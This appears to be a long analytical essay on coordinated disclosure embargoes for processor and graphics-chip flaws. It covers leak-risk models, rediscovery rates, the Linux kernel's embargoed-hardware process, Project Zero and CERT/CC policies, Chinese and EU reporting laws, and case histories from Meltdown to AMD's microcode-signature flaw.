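The unilateralist's curse applies to only some of the people who might have ended this embargo. Lendacky was probably protecting AMD's sales when he wrote his email, and in the model nobody acts from self-interest. The Register fits better, because its editors believed publication would serve the public and needed nobody's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues use journalists as an example. They concede that people who defied their peers have often turned out to be right, and that Daniel Ellsberg would apparently not have leaked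 the Pentagon Papers if he had followed their advice. Project Zero's deadlines also depend on its willingness to publish against a vendor's wishes.

### How likely was a leak?

Most leaks are mistakes. Somebody is careless, misreads a signal or reveals too much in writing. A simple model treats leaks as accidents that may happen at any organisation in any month.

Suppose each organisation that knows the secret has a 0.5% chance per month of letting it out, independently of the others. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate. One organisation keeping the secret for one month is an organisation-month, and the chance that the secret survives is 0.995 raised to the number of organisation-months.

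| Who knows, and for how long | Organisation-months | Chance the secret survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 organisations for seven months | 21 | 90% |
| 3 for two months, then 10 for three, then 50 for two | 136 | 51% |
| 50 organisations for seven months | 350 | 17% |

In both the second and third rows, 50 organisations know the secret by the end. Telling them in stages makes the secret about three times as likely to be kept, because most of them have only two months in which they could leak it. The real embargo grew similarly, from three chipmakers in June to dozens of organisations by the end.

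The results depend heavily on the assumed rate. If each organisation's monthly risk of a leak were 0.05%, fifty of them would keep a secret for seven months about 84% of the time. CERT/CC's record of only a few leaks in tens of thousands of cases suggests the lower rate is realistic for ordinary flaws. But Meltdown and Spectre were far more interesting than ordinary flaws and needed far more people. Microsoft's Eric Doerr said thousands worked on them across the industry, and he found it "honestly shocking" that the secret lasted as long as it did. For 2,000 people to have an even chance of keeping the secret for six months, each person's monthly risk of leaking it would have to be about 1 in 17,000.

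The model's weakest assumption is that the companies' risks of leaking were independent. Many of those risks came from the public Linux patch, which could have exposed the secret however discreet everyone else was. Leaks with a common source tend to happen together, so a secret shared by many organisations is more likely to survive than multiplying their separate odds suggests. But staged notification then helps less, because telling fewer companies doesn't hide a public patch.

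The risk of a leak is also probably highest near the end of an embargo. Unangst describes developers waiting with finished patches for the official signal. When they saw that the OpenSSL project had published some minor fixes, they assumed everything was out and released the fixes for serious flaws too. He thinks people who are tired of keeping a secret are quick to believe it is already out. If each organisation's monthly risk of a leak doubles to 1% in the last two months, the staged embargo's chance of surviving falls from 51% to 31%, because that is when most of the organisations know. For fifty organisations informed from the start, the chance falls from 17% to 10%.

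### How soon would somebody else find the flaws?

Even if every company had kept the secret, outsiders could still have found the flaws themselves. Researchers' estimates of how often separate parties find the same flaw differ widely. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted serious vulnerabilities that at least two separate parties had reported before a patch came out. They also reviewed earlier estimates by Andy Ozment, by Matthew Finifter and colleagues, by the bug-reporting company HackerOne with university researchers, and by the RAND Corporation.

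| Estimate | What it covers | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft security bulletins, 2002–2004 | just under 8% |
| Finifter and colleagues, 2013 | Chrome | 4.6% |
| HackerOne, 2015 | Simulated new software | 9% |
| HackerOne, 2015 | Simulated mature software | under 1% |
| RAND, 2017 | A small private collection of flaws unknown to vendors | 5.76% within a year, under 1% within 90 days |
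| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Chrome | 10.8% |
| The same | Android | 21.9% |
| The same | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.4% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Herr and colleagues used vendors' own records, which include reports from many outside researchers looking for bugs in the same popular products, often for a reward. RAND started with flaws that somebody was keeping secret and checked whether they later became public. Neither method would have counted a second finder who also kept quiet. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper, published in July 2017, also overcounted some cases because it included duplicate reports that Google's testing software had generated automatically. Correcting the data lowered their figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

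On these averages, rediscovery adds only modestly to the risk of an embargo failing. Spread evenly over the year, RAND's annual rate would add about 0.5 percentage points to the monthly risk, as much as telling one more organisation in the model above. The Android rate, treated as annual, would add about 2 points, as much as telling four more. The staged embargo's chance of lasting seven months would fall from 51% to 49% at RAND's rate, or to 44% at the Android rate. The effect is larger for a small group. Three companies' chance of keeping the secret that long would fall from 90% to 78% at the Android rate, and telling fewer people wouldn't reduce the risk of rediscovery.

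These figures are based on the assumption that every rediscovery ends the embargo. That is too pessimistic, since the Graz and Cyberus teams both reported Meltdown privately and waited. But the figures are much too optimistic about how likely multiple rediscoveries are. At the Android rate, the chance of two or more independent rediscoveries within seven months is only about 1%, yet those two teams found Meltdown within about a week of each other, after it had gone unnoticed in processors for years.

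Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, had a similar history. According to Herr and colleagues, it went undiscovered for three years until Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. In their Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so the first finder has reason to suspect that others will soon find the flaw too. The published average rediscovery rates are for software flaws and predate large-scale searches by AI systems, so they are probably too low for a processor flaw in a popular research area.

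### Why wider embargoes should be shorter

The leak model also shows how long an embargo of a given size can safely run. Suppose a coordinator wants at least an 80% chance of secrecy and again assumes a 0.5% monthly risk of a leak from each organisation. That allows about 45 organisation-months, so including more organisations means a shorter embargo.

The last column of the table below accounts for the time organisations need to prepare their fixes. The calculation assumes that this time averages two months and varies independently between organisations, with a few taking much longer than the rest (an exponential distribution).

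| Organisations told | Chance of a leak in any one month | Months until the chance of secrecy falls to 80% | Average months until the slowest fix is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 14.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.9 | 9.0 |

Three organisations have ample time to finish their work in secret. Ten will often run slightly over, and fifty have no realistic chance of all finishing before a leak. When more organisations are involved, the work takes longer and the secret is likely to leak sooner, so the coordinator must either tell fewer organisations at first or publish before everyone is ready.

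This supports CERT/CC's advice that cases involving more vendors need shorter embargoes, although Manion emphasised the more practical reason that vendors work at different speeds. A vendor that develops a fix usually wants to release it as soon as it is ready. When more vendors take part, more of them will be holding finished patches, as OpenBSD was, while their users remain exposed.

For a coordinator, another month of secrecy is worth the risk only if the extra protection companies can add in that month outweighs the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. That protection has to be worth 1.5% of the harm when three organisations have been informed, and 22% when fifty have. The harm shrinks as fixes go into service, so the same risk of a leak becomes easier to accept late in an embargo.

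In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu studied a simpler case, in which a coordinator sets a deadline and a single vendor decides when to release a patch. In their model, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the coordinator should set a shorter deadline. This is harder with several vendors, because a deadline that speeds up the slowest may also expose the customers of another that is already working as fast as it can.

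Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring, in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2022), listed the 70 possible orders of the main events, such as a fix becoming ready, the public learning of the flaw and attacks beginning. They then calculated how often good orders would come up by chance, so that coordinators could tell whether they were doing better than that. Coordinators need many cases to make this comparison. In the staged model above, a secret lasts seven months about half the time, so one embargo that lasted nearly that long is very little evidence of how well the companies ran it.

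## What rules now govern hardware embargoes?

No single authority governs hardware embargoes, and most of the rules are voluntary. The most detailed are in the Linux kernel's *Embargoed hardware issues* document, which its developers adopted in August 2019. Under these rules, developers from rival companies work on a flaw together on a private mailing list, and anyone who breaks secrecy loses access to future cases. But a chipmaker can still bring the developers in late. Project Zero sets its own disclosure deadlines, and Chinese and European laws now require companies to report some flaws to governments.

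### What the kernel developers wanted

The Linux process came out of a mailing-list discussion that Jiri Kosina of SUSE started in September 2018, a few weeks after Foreshadow became public. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Kosina (2018) wrote that the developers already had a reasonable procedure for bugs with a single, self-contained fix but were not ready for cases like Meltdown. He thought the fixes had come out in time, but only by irregular means and with lasting personal and commercial harm to almost everyone involved.

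Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, mostly blamed outside restrictions. Lutomirski (2018) wrote that hardly any main kernel developers outside Intel had heard about Meltdown and Spectre early enough, and that those few had no way to talk to the Linux distributors. He proposed a small team for severe cases, with a written procedure that chipmakers would be willing to use.

Thomas Gleixner thought Foreshadow had gone much better because Intel had told the developers fairly early and let everyone involved talk to each other. He concluded that an embargo can work only if whoever controls the issue tells the developers in time, "putting all cards on the table", and does not set "silly restrictions" on who can talk to whom (Gleixner 2018).

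Even with Foreshadow and the fourth Spectre variant, the developers had no simple way to bring in a colleague whose help they needed. Gleixner recalled that it took almost two months to bring in Greg Kroah-Hartman, the stable-kernel maintainer. BPF is a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, and the developers could not consult its specialists in time.

Confidentiality agreements were a large part of the problem. Lutomirski wanted "the opposite of an NDA", meaning a gentlemen's agreement that would let the relevant people talk among themselves despite any contracts they had already signed. He also wanted a fixed end date that developers could refuse to extend. Theodore Ts'o, another developer, replied that if the only penalty was exclusion from the next case, nobody needed to sign anything. Kroah-Hartman added that some developers were not legally allowed to sign such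 agreements.

Gleixner proposed a written memorandum of understanding, administered by a few coordinators whom the industry already trusted. They would not sign non-disclosure agreements and could tell individual developers what they needed to know.

Competition between chipmakers made it harder to design such a group. LWN's *Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs* (2018) quotes a speaker who warned that chipmakers will stay away from a group of developers that is talking to a competitor. He concluded that the contact for each type of processor should be the developer who maintains the kernel's code for it. A reader objected that this would not separate Intel from AMD, whose chips share an architecture. The developers ended up with one contact point for all chipmakers and a separate list for each flaw.

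### How the Linux process works

Under the Linux kernel's rules, someone who finds a hardware flaw emails an encrypted address run by three "hardware security officers": Linus Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner. Their team is separate from the one that handles ordinary kernel bugs. The email should describe the problem and list the chips known to be affected. The reporter is also responsible for promptly contacting the other affected chipmakers, a duty that the 2019 documentation did not include.

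The officers then set up an encrypted mailing list for that flaw alone. They choose the first developers for the expertise the problem requires, and confirm that each accepts the rules before the reporter tells the developers anything. Together these developers form the response team, which handles the flaw from then on.

The reporter should also give the team a list of every organisation that already knows about the vulnerability or should. The team can then ask those organisations to name experts. With such a list, a response team could have brought together the Linux distributors that Intel kept apart in 2017.

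Work on the private list resembles ordinary kernel development. Developers post patches, review each other's code and keep the results in a private repository. They may not discuss the flaw anywhere else or test patches on shared machines, such as their employer's build servers. The list software decrypts each message and re-encrypts it for every subscriber. A few Linux Foundation technicians could therefore read messages in principle, but their employment contracts require them to keep the contents secret.

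Any participant can suggest another expert. If that person works for an organisation on the reporter's list, the team asks the organisation to take part. Otherwise, the team tells the reporter, who has five working days to object and must have a compelling reason. The 2019 version had no right of objection, so this later change gave chipmakers more say over who joins. But they can't delay an expert by failing to answer, because silence counts as consent, and five working days is far shorter than the wait for Kroah-Hartman in 2018.

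The memorandum of understanding takes the place of a non-disclosure agreement, which the team cannot sign because it is not a formal body. Every developer pledges to keep the information confidential. Anyone who breaks the pledge immediately loses access to the current case and all related lists. The officers exclude that person from future cases and immediately inform the other parties.

OpenBSD incurred the same kind of penalty after KRACK, but here the penalty is written down and one team applies it. According to the documentation, it is "a highly effective deterrent". That is plausible for specialists who need to hear about processor flaws to do their work, though the documentation gives no examples.

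The parties negotiate the embargo's end date. They should keep the embargo to the minimum time needed to develop and test the fixes, and should not extend it to suit a conference talk or for other non-technical reasons. Developers object to extensions because the public kernel keeps changing, so they have to keep revising a finished patch until they can release it. But the process sets no maximum length. Lutomirski wanted a right to refuse extensions, but the process does not include one.

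### Who gets the patches early?

Some companies seem to have treated the private list as a way to get advance warning. In October 2023 Kees Cook of Google rewrote part of the process to rule this out. Cook wrote in *Documentation*, the note to his patch, that there had been "a repeated misunderstanding" about the list's purpose. He said it existed only to coordinate fixes, which everyone would receive at the same time on publication. Kroah-Hartman accepted the change and said it matched the rules people already received when they joined a list.

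In 2024 Kroah-Hartman, with Gleixner and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, added a section on "early access". Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Documentation*, his note to that change, that many companies had tried to get around the process through "lies, subterfuge, and other side channels", and had sometimes involved unsuspecting lawyers.

The new section lets an affected chipmaker's representative on the list give the patches to the chipmaker's security team at any time, as long as the kernel developers know. The chipmaker can then pass them to business partners for testing and preparation, under its own written security procedure. In return, it accepts responsibility for any leak by its staff or partners. Kroah-Hartman reasoned that chipmakers already had the contracts needed for this kind of sharing.

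The Linux kernel documentation still contained both rules in November 2026. A cloud company therefore can't get advance notice from the kernel developers, but it may get the patches early from Intel or AMD. Early access helps with testing, which suffered badly under the 2017 embargo. It also lets the chipmakers choose which customers hear first, which was one of the main complaints in 2018.

### CERT/CC, FIRST and ISO/IEC

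The Linux process covers only one operating system. The rest of the industry has general guidance, much of which existed before Meltdown. CERT/CC recommends notifying organisations in three tiers that follow the supply chain, and the 2017 embargo roughly followed that order. Vendors whose policies don't allow a long embargo belong in the second tier, even if they make an affected component. The third tier, which Manion expected coordinators to need only rarely, includes major service providers, companies that users depend on to download patches, and emergency response teams.

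FIRST published guidelines on multi-party disclosure in 2017 and revised them in 2020. According to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), the guidelines describe typical cases and how each affects finders, vendors and users. CERT/CC and others have since built VINCE, an online platform where a coordinator and many vendors can work on a case together. The paper classes a disclosure as large-scale if it involves at least five vendors. One such case, KRACK, began with at least six vendors and eventually involved 84.

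The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have two standards on handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they investigate and fix flaws internally. In 2022 the two bodies added ISO/IEC TR 5895, a technical report on multi-party cases that contains only guidance, not requirements.

More guidance would probably not have changed much in 2017. Manion told the Senate that existing advice allowed the companies to warn governments and include more vendors, and that they only had to strike a different balance. He also doubted that one global coordinator could handle nearly every multi-party case. He suggested a more formal network of coordinators instead, perhaps of national response teams, but recognised that government involvement might deter vendors.

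### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. Since 2021, if a vendor releases a fix within that time, the team has waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A vendor that expects to finish within 14 days after the deadline can ask for an extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

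The same policy applies to hardware, although Google Project Zero (2019) acknowledges that chipmakers can find it very hard to produce fixes quickly. By July 2025 it had granted longer extensions in only ten of 2,103 cases, so a chipmaker has little reason to expect one. The longest of the ten was Meltdown and Spectre, which Project Zero counts as one case and lists at 216 days. The next longest, for a flaw in Samsung's phone modems, was 174 days.

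Vendors usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Of 1,927 reports since February 2015, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Most of the reports presumably concerned flaws that one vendor could repair alone, so the figures are weak evidence of whether 90 days is enough for a case like Spectre.

Project Zero also refuses by default to share its reports with other affected organisations, and asks vendors, as Horn did in 2017, not to share them unnecessarily. It has found that sharing under embargo leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

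Project Zero's biggest recent change is a trial that started in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to help companies that have to pass on another vendor's fix but often don't know that one is coming. He argued that attackers would gain little because the notice contains no technical details.

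The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed a report made to AMD on 9 October about its Radeon graphics products, with a deadline of 7 January 2027. Six reports were past their deadlines without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. This is some evidence that the team doesn't favour its parent company.

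Willis's argument works well for an ordinary bug, since everyone assumes a complicated product has some. It is less convincing for a flaw like Spectre. Under the current trial, Project Zero would have announced by about 8 June 2017 that it had reported a processor flaw to Intel, AMD and Arm on the same day. Researchers could have guessed the problem lay in something all three designs shared. The Graz team started testing Meltdown in December because of a hint not much stronger than that. But Debian and the smaller cloud hosts would have known from June that something was coming, even if they could not have prepared specific fixes.

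The table compares these arrangements with the 2017 embargo.

| Arrangement | Who sets the date | Who may be told | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 embargo | Project Zero, after consulting the companies | Whoever the chipmakers chose | Google ended the embargo; no known penalty |
| Linux process | The parties negotiate it | Developers who accept the pledge, plus the chipmakers' own partners | The officers tell the parties and exclude whoever broke the pledge |
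| CERT/CC's approach | The coordinator and vendors, with less time for wider cases | Vendors first, then service providers and response teams if necessary | No formal penalty, but a coordinator may withhold notice next time |
| Project Zero | Project Zero, normally at 90 days | The vendor; the public learns only that a report exists | No stated penalty; the team may publish early if the vendor agrees |

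### Laws that require reporting

Embargo participants can change any of these arrangements by agreement, but not the laws that apply to them. China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They also forbid sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

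If Intel gave Lenovo early warning of a flaw today, as it did in 2017, Lenovo would probably have to tell the ministry within two days. Anyone who includes a large Chinese manufacturer in an embargo should therefore assume that the Chinese government will learn of the flaw too.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and more information within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Manufacturers file these reports through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September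 (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

The duty to report applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, note that good-faith research does not count. Under this rule, the chipmakers would not have had to report Meltdown or Spectre in 2017, since they knew of no attacks. Ruohonen and Timmers also worry that companies may fail to report exploitation if they alone judge the evidence.

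If a company did find evidence of an attack during an embargo, many more organisations would soon know about the flaw. The warning goes to ENISA and a national response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. For a common processor, that could mean 27 national teams and ENISA. In the leak model used earlier, with a 0.5% monthly risk for each organisation, adding these 28 for two months would cut the chance of keeping the secret by about a quarter. That may overstate the danger, since Manion knew of no leak by US-CERT or its sister teams. There is also less secrecy to protect once attackers are using a flaw.

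During negotiations on the law, some companies and governments feared that sensitive information would spread too widely. As a compromise, a national team may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances if the manufacturer asks. One accepted reason is that sharing the report would create an imminent, serious security risk, and participants in a hardware embargo could easily argue that it would. Ruohonen and Timmers thought the exceptions were loose enough to cover most cases. The European Commission has since adopted a more detailed regulation on such delays, so national teams may now have less freedom to delay reports than they expected.

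### Which complaints remain?

The Linux process deals best with the isolation that developers faced in 2017. Those working on the same flaw can now talk to each other whichever company employs them, which was Gleixner's second condition. His first condition, early notice, still depends on the chipmaker, because the process sets no deadline for contacting the officers and cannot compel a chipmaker to contact them. In the 2018 discussion, Gleixner said he wanted to hear about a flaw as soon as possible, because he would rather keep a finished fix in a private repository for a month or two than rush when an embargo broke early. The main pressure on chipmakers to give early notice is commercial, since so many of their customers run Linux.

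Debian and Oracle, which Intel left out in 2017, now each have an "ambassador" who can explain the process to colleagues. Having an ambassador makes them easier to find but does not guarantee that they will be notified, because ambassadors join a case only when asked. Small cloud hosts have gained even less, since they have no right to early patches and a chipmaker is more likely to count Amazon as a partner than a company like Divio. The BSD projects still depend on a chipmaker or another participant to include them.

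Embargoed patches remain difficult to test. Kernel developers normally rely on automated systems that try each patch on many configurations, and Gleixner wrote in 2018 that these systems needed an "embargo mode". The current ban on shared test machines keeps patches secret, but it also removes one of the best ways to find mistakes in them. Early access partly makes up for this by letting chipmakers and their partners run their own tests.

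Outside China, governments still have no general right to early warning. The Cyber Resilience Act would bring European authorities into an embargo only after attacks had begun, which is later than the US senators wanted in 2018. It would not help a hospital prepare for a flaw that attackers had not yet exploited.

Breaking a Linux embargo now carries a formal penalty, but the penalty applies to individual developers and is still ineffective against a chipmaker whose help the others need. In a 2024 note, Kroah-Hartman accused many companies of deceit but did not mention excluding any of them. The remedy was to rewrite the rules so that chipmakers could share the patches openly. A company that breaks a separate confidentiality agreement may still be sued, but none of the guidance provides for a fine.

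The officers also have to distinguish bad faith from carelessness. Tom Lendacky, now AMD's ambassador for the Linux process, wrote an email on 26 December 2017 that helped reporters work out Meltdown. The pledge didn't exist yet, and his current role suggests that neither AMD nor the kernel developers saw the email as a betrayal.

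## Have later hardware embargoes held?

Most of the well-documented embargoes have held. Of the fourteen hardware embargoes in the table below, only Zenbleed's clearly ended before its agreed date. News of at least two others got out early, but without a working attack, and the companies kept to their timetable. Even when an embargo held, users did not always have a fix by the agreed date.

The table covers flaws in processors and graphics chips that became public after January 2018, that an attacker could exploit through software alone, and that more than one organisation had to deal with. This rule leaves out attacks such as DDRop, which requires inserting a small circuit board beside a server's memory (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The selection favours famous and recent cases, so the table can't be used to calculate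 a failure rate. If an embargo leaked to criminals unnoticed, the table would also show it as a success. "Apparently" means that there is no sign the embargo ended early, but the companies never published the planned date.

| Flaw | First report | Publication | Who took part | Did the date hold? | What got out early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 4 | February 2018 | 21 May 2018 | Google, Microsoft, three chipmakers, other system makers | Slipped by about two weeks, then held | A magazine reported eight secret flaws on 3 May |
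| Foreshadow (L1TF) | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | Two academic teams, Intel, system and hypervisor makers | Yes | Probably one of the same eight |
| MDS | 2018 | 14 May 2019 | Several research teams, Intel, system makers | Yes, but one variant stayed secret until November | Nothing known |
| Downfall | August 2022 | 8 August 2023 | One researcher, Intel and its partners | Yes | Nothing known |
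| Zenbleed | 15 May 2023 | 24 July 2023 | Google, AMD, kernel and hypervisor makers | No | AMD released a fix early |
| LeftoverLocals | September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | Trail of Bits, CERT/CC, seven graphics-chip makers | Moved once, then held | Nothing known |
| AMD microcode signatures | 25 September 2024 | 3 February 2025 | Google, AMD, computer and motherboard makers | Apparently | ASUS listed the fix in January |
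| Branch Privilege Injection | September 2024 | 13 May 2025 | ETH Zurich, Intel, computer makers | Yes | Nothing known |
| AMD scheduler flaws | Not public | 8 July 2025 | AMD, Microsoft, system makers | Apparently | Nothing known |
| VMScape | June 2025 | 11 September 2025 | ETH Zurich, Intel, AMD, Linux developers | Yes | Nothing known |
| AMD opcode cache flaw | By November 2025 | 12 May 2026 | At least AMD and Xen | Apparently | Nothing known |
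| Interrupt Injection | 5 February 2026 | 6 August 2026 | Two MIT researchers, AMD, Intel, Linux developers | Apparently | Nothing known |
| Branch Target Reuse | By July 2026 | 29 September 2026 | VUSec, chipmakers, Linux developers, Oracle | Apparently | The Linux fix, in July |
| AMD Turin flaws | Not public | November 2026 | At least AMD, Google, Xen and Linux developers | Apparently | The microcode, in September |

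### Foreshadow and the leak to c't

Researchers at KU Leuven told Intel about Foreshadow on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown became public. A second academic group reported it later that month. When a program tried to read a page of memory that the operating system had marked as absent, vulnerable Intel chips speculatively computed with whatever data their innermost cache held at that address. A rented virtual machine could use this to read data belonging to the host or to other customers. The embargo lasted 223 days, a week longer than the one on Meltdown and Spectre.

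Intel let kernel developers talk to each other this time, but did not give them a workable way to do so. Gleixner recalled that they set up an encrypted mailing list themselves, which allowed something close to normal kernel development. Reviewing and testing the patches remained difficult. The list was a forerunner of those the Linux process now uses.

Some embargoed information became public on 3 May 2018, when the German magazine c't reported that researchers had found eight new flaws in Intel processors. The English version, *Spectre-NG*, on the website of c't's publisher, Heise, called the flaws Spectre Next Generation and described the information as exclusive. *Spectre Watch* (Smith, 2018) noted that Intel issued a statement the same day, apparently in response. According to SC Magazine, Intel had reportedly classed four of the flaws as high risk and four as medium.

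One of the eight was variant 4, which let a program speculatively read an old value from memory before a newer one had replaced it. TechTarget reported that Jann Horn had found it in February and that Ken Johnson of Microsoft had found it independently. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have fallen on about 7 May. The Register's *Second wave of Spectre-like flaws won't be fixed for a while* (2018) relayed a report from Heise that Intel wanted to wait until at least 21 May. A 14-day extension is the longest Project Zero normally gives. Intel (2018) lists 21 May as the disclosure date in its advisory, so the later date held.

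Foreshadow was probably another of the eight. The Register warned in May that some fixes for operating systems and virtual machines might not arrive until the third quarter, and Foreshadow, which was especially dangerous for virtual machines, came out in August. If so, its embargo held for more than three months after the press learned that something was coming.

The c't story is the strongest evidence in the table that a participant leaked information, since the magazine could hardly have identified eight unpublished flaws and their severity from public patches. It did less damage than the January 2018 leak because it disclosed the number and severity of the flaws but not how they worked.

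### MDS and the argument over how long to wait

Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) is a group of flaws in Intel processors, named RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad by the people who found them. The flaws let a program pick up data that other programs had just moved through small buffers inside the processor. According to the encyclopaedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability*, Intel's hardware changes against Spectre left its Coffee Lake chips even more exposed than older ones.

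Several teams found parts of MDS independently. One was VUSec, the security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where brainsmoke had been a doctoral student. VUSec told Intel in September 2018, and the flaws became public eight months later. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported at the time that, according to the university, Intel had wanted to wait another six months. NRC also reported that Intel had offered a $40,000 reward plus another $80,000, and that the researchers saw this as an attempt to play down the problem and declined.

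The two sides also disagreed about scope. Intel's May 2019 fixes did not stop a variant that used TSX, a feature for grouping several memory operations into one. VUSec said it had sent Intel a working example in September 2018 and Intel had overlooked it. The researchers agreed to keep this variant secret until Intel published it on 12 November 2019. They then warned that the fix was still incomplete, and Intel disclosed another related flaw in January 2020.

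MDS therefore counts as an embargo that held, even though the participants distrusted each other. VUSec had some of the power that Project Zero had in 2017, because it could publish without Intel's agreement. But it stayed silent for six months after May, so customers who had installed every update believed they were safe from the whole group of flaws, and the people who knew otherwise could not tell them. An extension for an unfinished repair is easier to defend if the vendor admits that the first repair was partial.

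### Downfall, Zenbleed and complaints about delay

Downfall had the longest embargo in the table. The researcher Daniel Moghimi told Intel in August 2022 that an instruction for gathering scattered data from memory could leak other programs' data. Intel published its fix almost a year later and warned that some programs might run up to 50% slower with it.

In November 2023 several buyers sued Intel in a federal court in California. They said Intel had received reports of similar weaknesses in the same family of instructions in 2018 and had kept selling affected chips without repairing the design. Their complaint was mainly about those five years and the slower computers, and only partly about the embargo, but it resembles Hastings and Sethumadhavan's argument that chipmakers gain from delay. A lawsuit doesn't establish that Intel delayed for this reason. Still, a company that asks for a year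 of secrecy while selling the product has to expect people to ask whether it delayed for its own gain, and Intel could have answered that more easily if the embargo had lasted three months.

Zenbleed's embargo was far shorter but still ended early. The flaw let a program on AMD's Zen 2 processors read data that other programs had left in the processor's registers, its fastest storage. Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, reported it to AMD on 15 May 2023. By his account, AMD unexpectedly published patches on 20 July, before the agreed date. He then proposed warning the main Linux distributors privately, and published the details on 24 July. AMD did not expect to have firmware fixes for most of its affected desktop and laptop chips until the last months of the year.

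AMD had the most to lose from early publication, and nothing suggests it meant to end the embargo. More likely, one part of the company released a finished fix without checking the date with everyone else. In the stag-hunt terms used earlier, AMD wanted to wait but failed to.

### LeftoverLocals and seven competing chipmakers

LeftoverLocals was a harder test of cooperation because the affected companies had no common supplier and no single company was responsible for the problem. Graphics chips contain a small, fast working area called local memory. On vulnerable chips, this memory kept its contents when one program finished and another started, so the second program could read data left by the first.

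Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used this in *LeftoverLocals* to spy on a language model that another user was running on the same AMD graphics card. Each answer leaked about 181 megabytes of data, enough to reconstruct the text closely. The attacking program could be under ten lines long. A secret like this is hard to keep because anyone who heard the idea could have tried it the same day.

The two researchers, from the security firm Trail of Bits, reported the flaw to CERT/CC, which contacted NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Arm, Intel, Qualcomm and Imagination. The process took about 125 days. Publication was first planned for December 2023 but moved to 16 January 2024 because some vendors wanted more time. Nothing is known to have leaked.

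NVIDIA's silence is especially significant because it could have told customers, without putting any of its own at risk, that AMD's cards exposed their private conversations. NVIDIA confirmed that its chips were not affected, possibly because earlier researchers had already found similar leaks in them. Unlike AMD in 2017, it had no second flaw like Spectre to worry about. It presumably expected to need the same courtesy from its competitors one day, or thought the sales it might gain weren't worth the damage to its reputation.

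The embargo was better at keeping the vulnerability secret than at getting devices fixed. CERT/CC tried repeatedly to reach Apple, which did not respond until 13 January, three days before publication. Apple had fixed its newest chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still seemed vulnerable when the researchers tested it that week. Qualcomm had patched some devices. AMD was still considering what to do two weeks after publication. Intel never answered, although the researchers found no leak on the two Intel chips they tested.

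Imagination's case shows how including more companies in an embargo can help. Trail of Bits had seen no problem on the one Imagination chip it tested, but Google found that others were vulnerable. Imagination released a fix to its customers in December, before publication. If Trail of Bits had told only the companies whose products failed its own tests, Imagination might not have heard of the flaw until publication day.

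CERT/CC could find the right companies and give them all the same date, but it couldn't make them answer or write a patch. Users who wanted immediate protection had to change every program that used local memory so that it cleared that memory before finishing. Sorensen and Khlaaf conceded that many users would find this difficult, because such code is often deep inside libraries that other people wrote.

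### Did ASUS give away AMD's secret?

AMD processors check a digital signature before they accept new microcode, so that only AMD can change how the processors work. In September 2024 Google told AMD that its researchers could forge these signatures. The check used a method called CMAC to reduce each update to a short fingerprint, but CMAC is unsafe for this purpose once an attacker knows the key. All chips of a given design had to hold the same key, and on several generations AMD had used an example key printed in a US government standard.

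According to Google's advisory, AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December 2024. Google made what it called a one-off exception to its disclosure policy and waited 131 days before publishing. The fix had to go through computer makers, as Intel's microcode had in 2017.

ASUS, one of those makers, too soon listed a fix for an "AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability", dated 16 January 2025, on the updates page for one of its gaming motherboards. Ormandy (2025) pointed this out on 21 January in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post to a public security mailing list. He was "not thrilled", because the ASUS download was the only public copy of the patch and Linux users could not yet get it. He added that people on a hobbyist forum were discussing how to extract such patches. ASUS deleted the entry within a day or so.

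The leak revealed that the flaw existed and included a copy of the repair. Readers could tell from the flaw's name which part of the processor to examine. This gave specialists a lot to work with, perhaps more than Lendacky's email did in 2017, and the key itself was in a published document. Still, no working attack is known to have appeared in the 13 days between Ormandy's message and the joint announcement by AMD and Google on 3 February. Google then withheld the full method and its tools until 5 March, as planned, to give customers more time.

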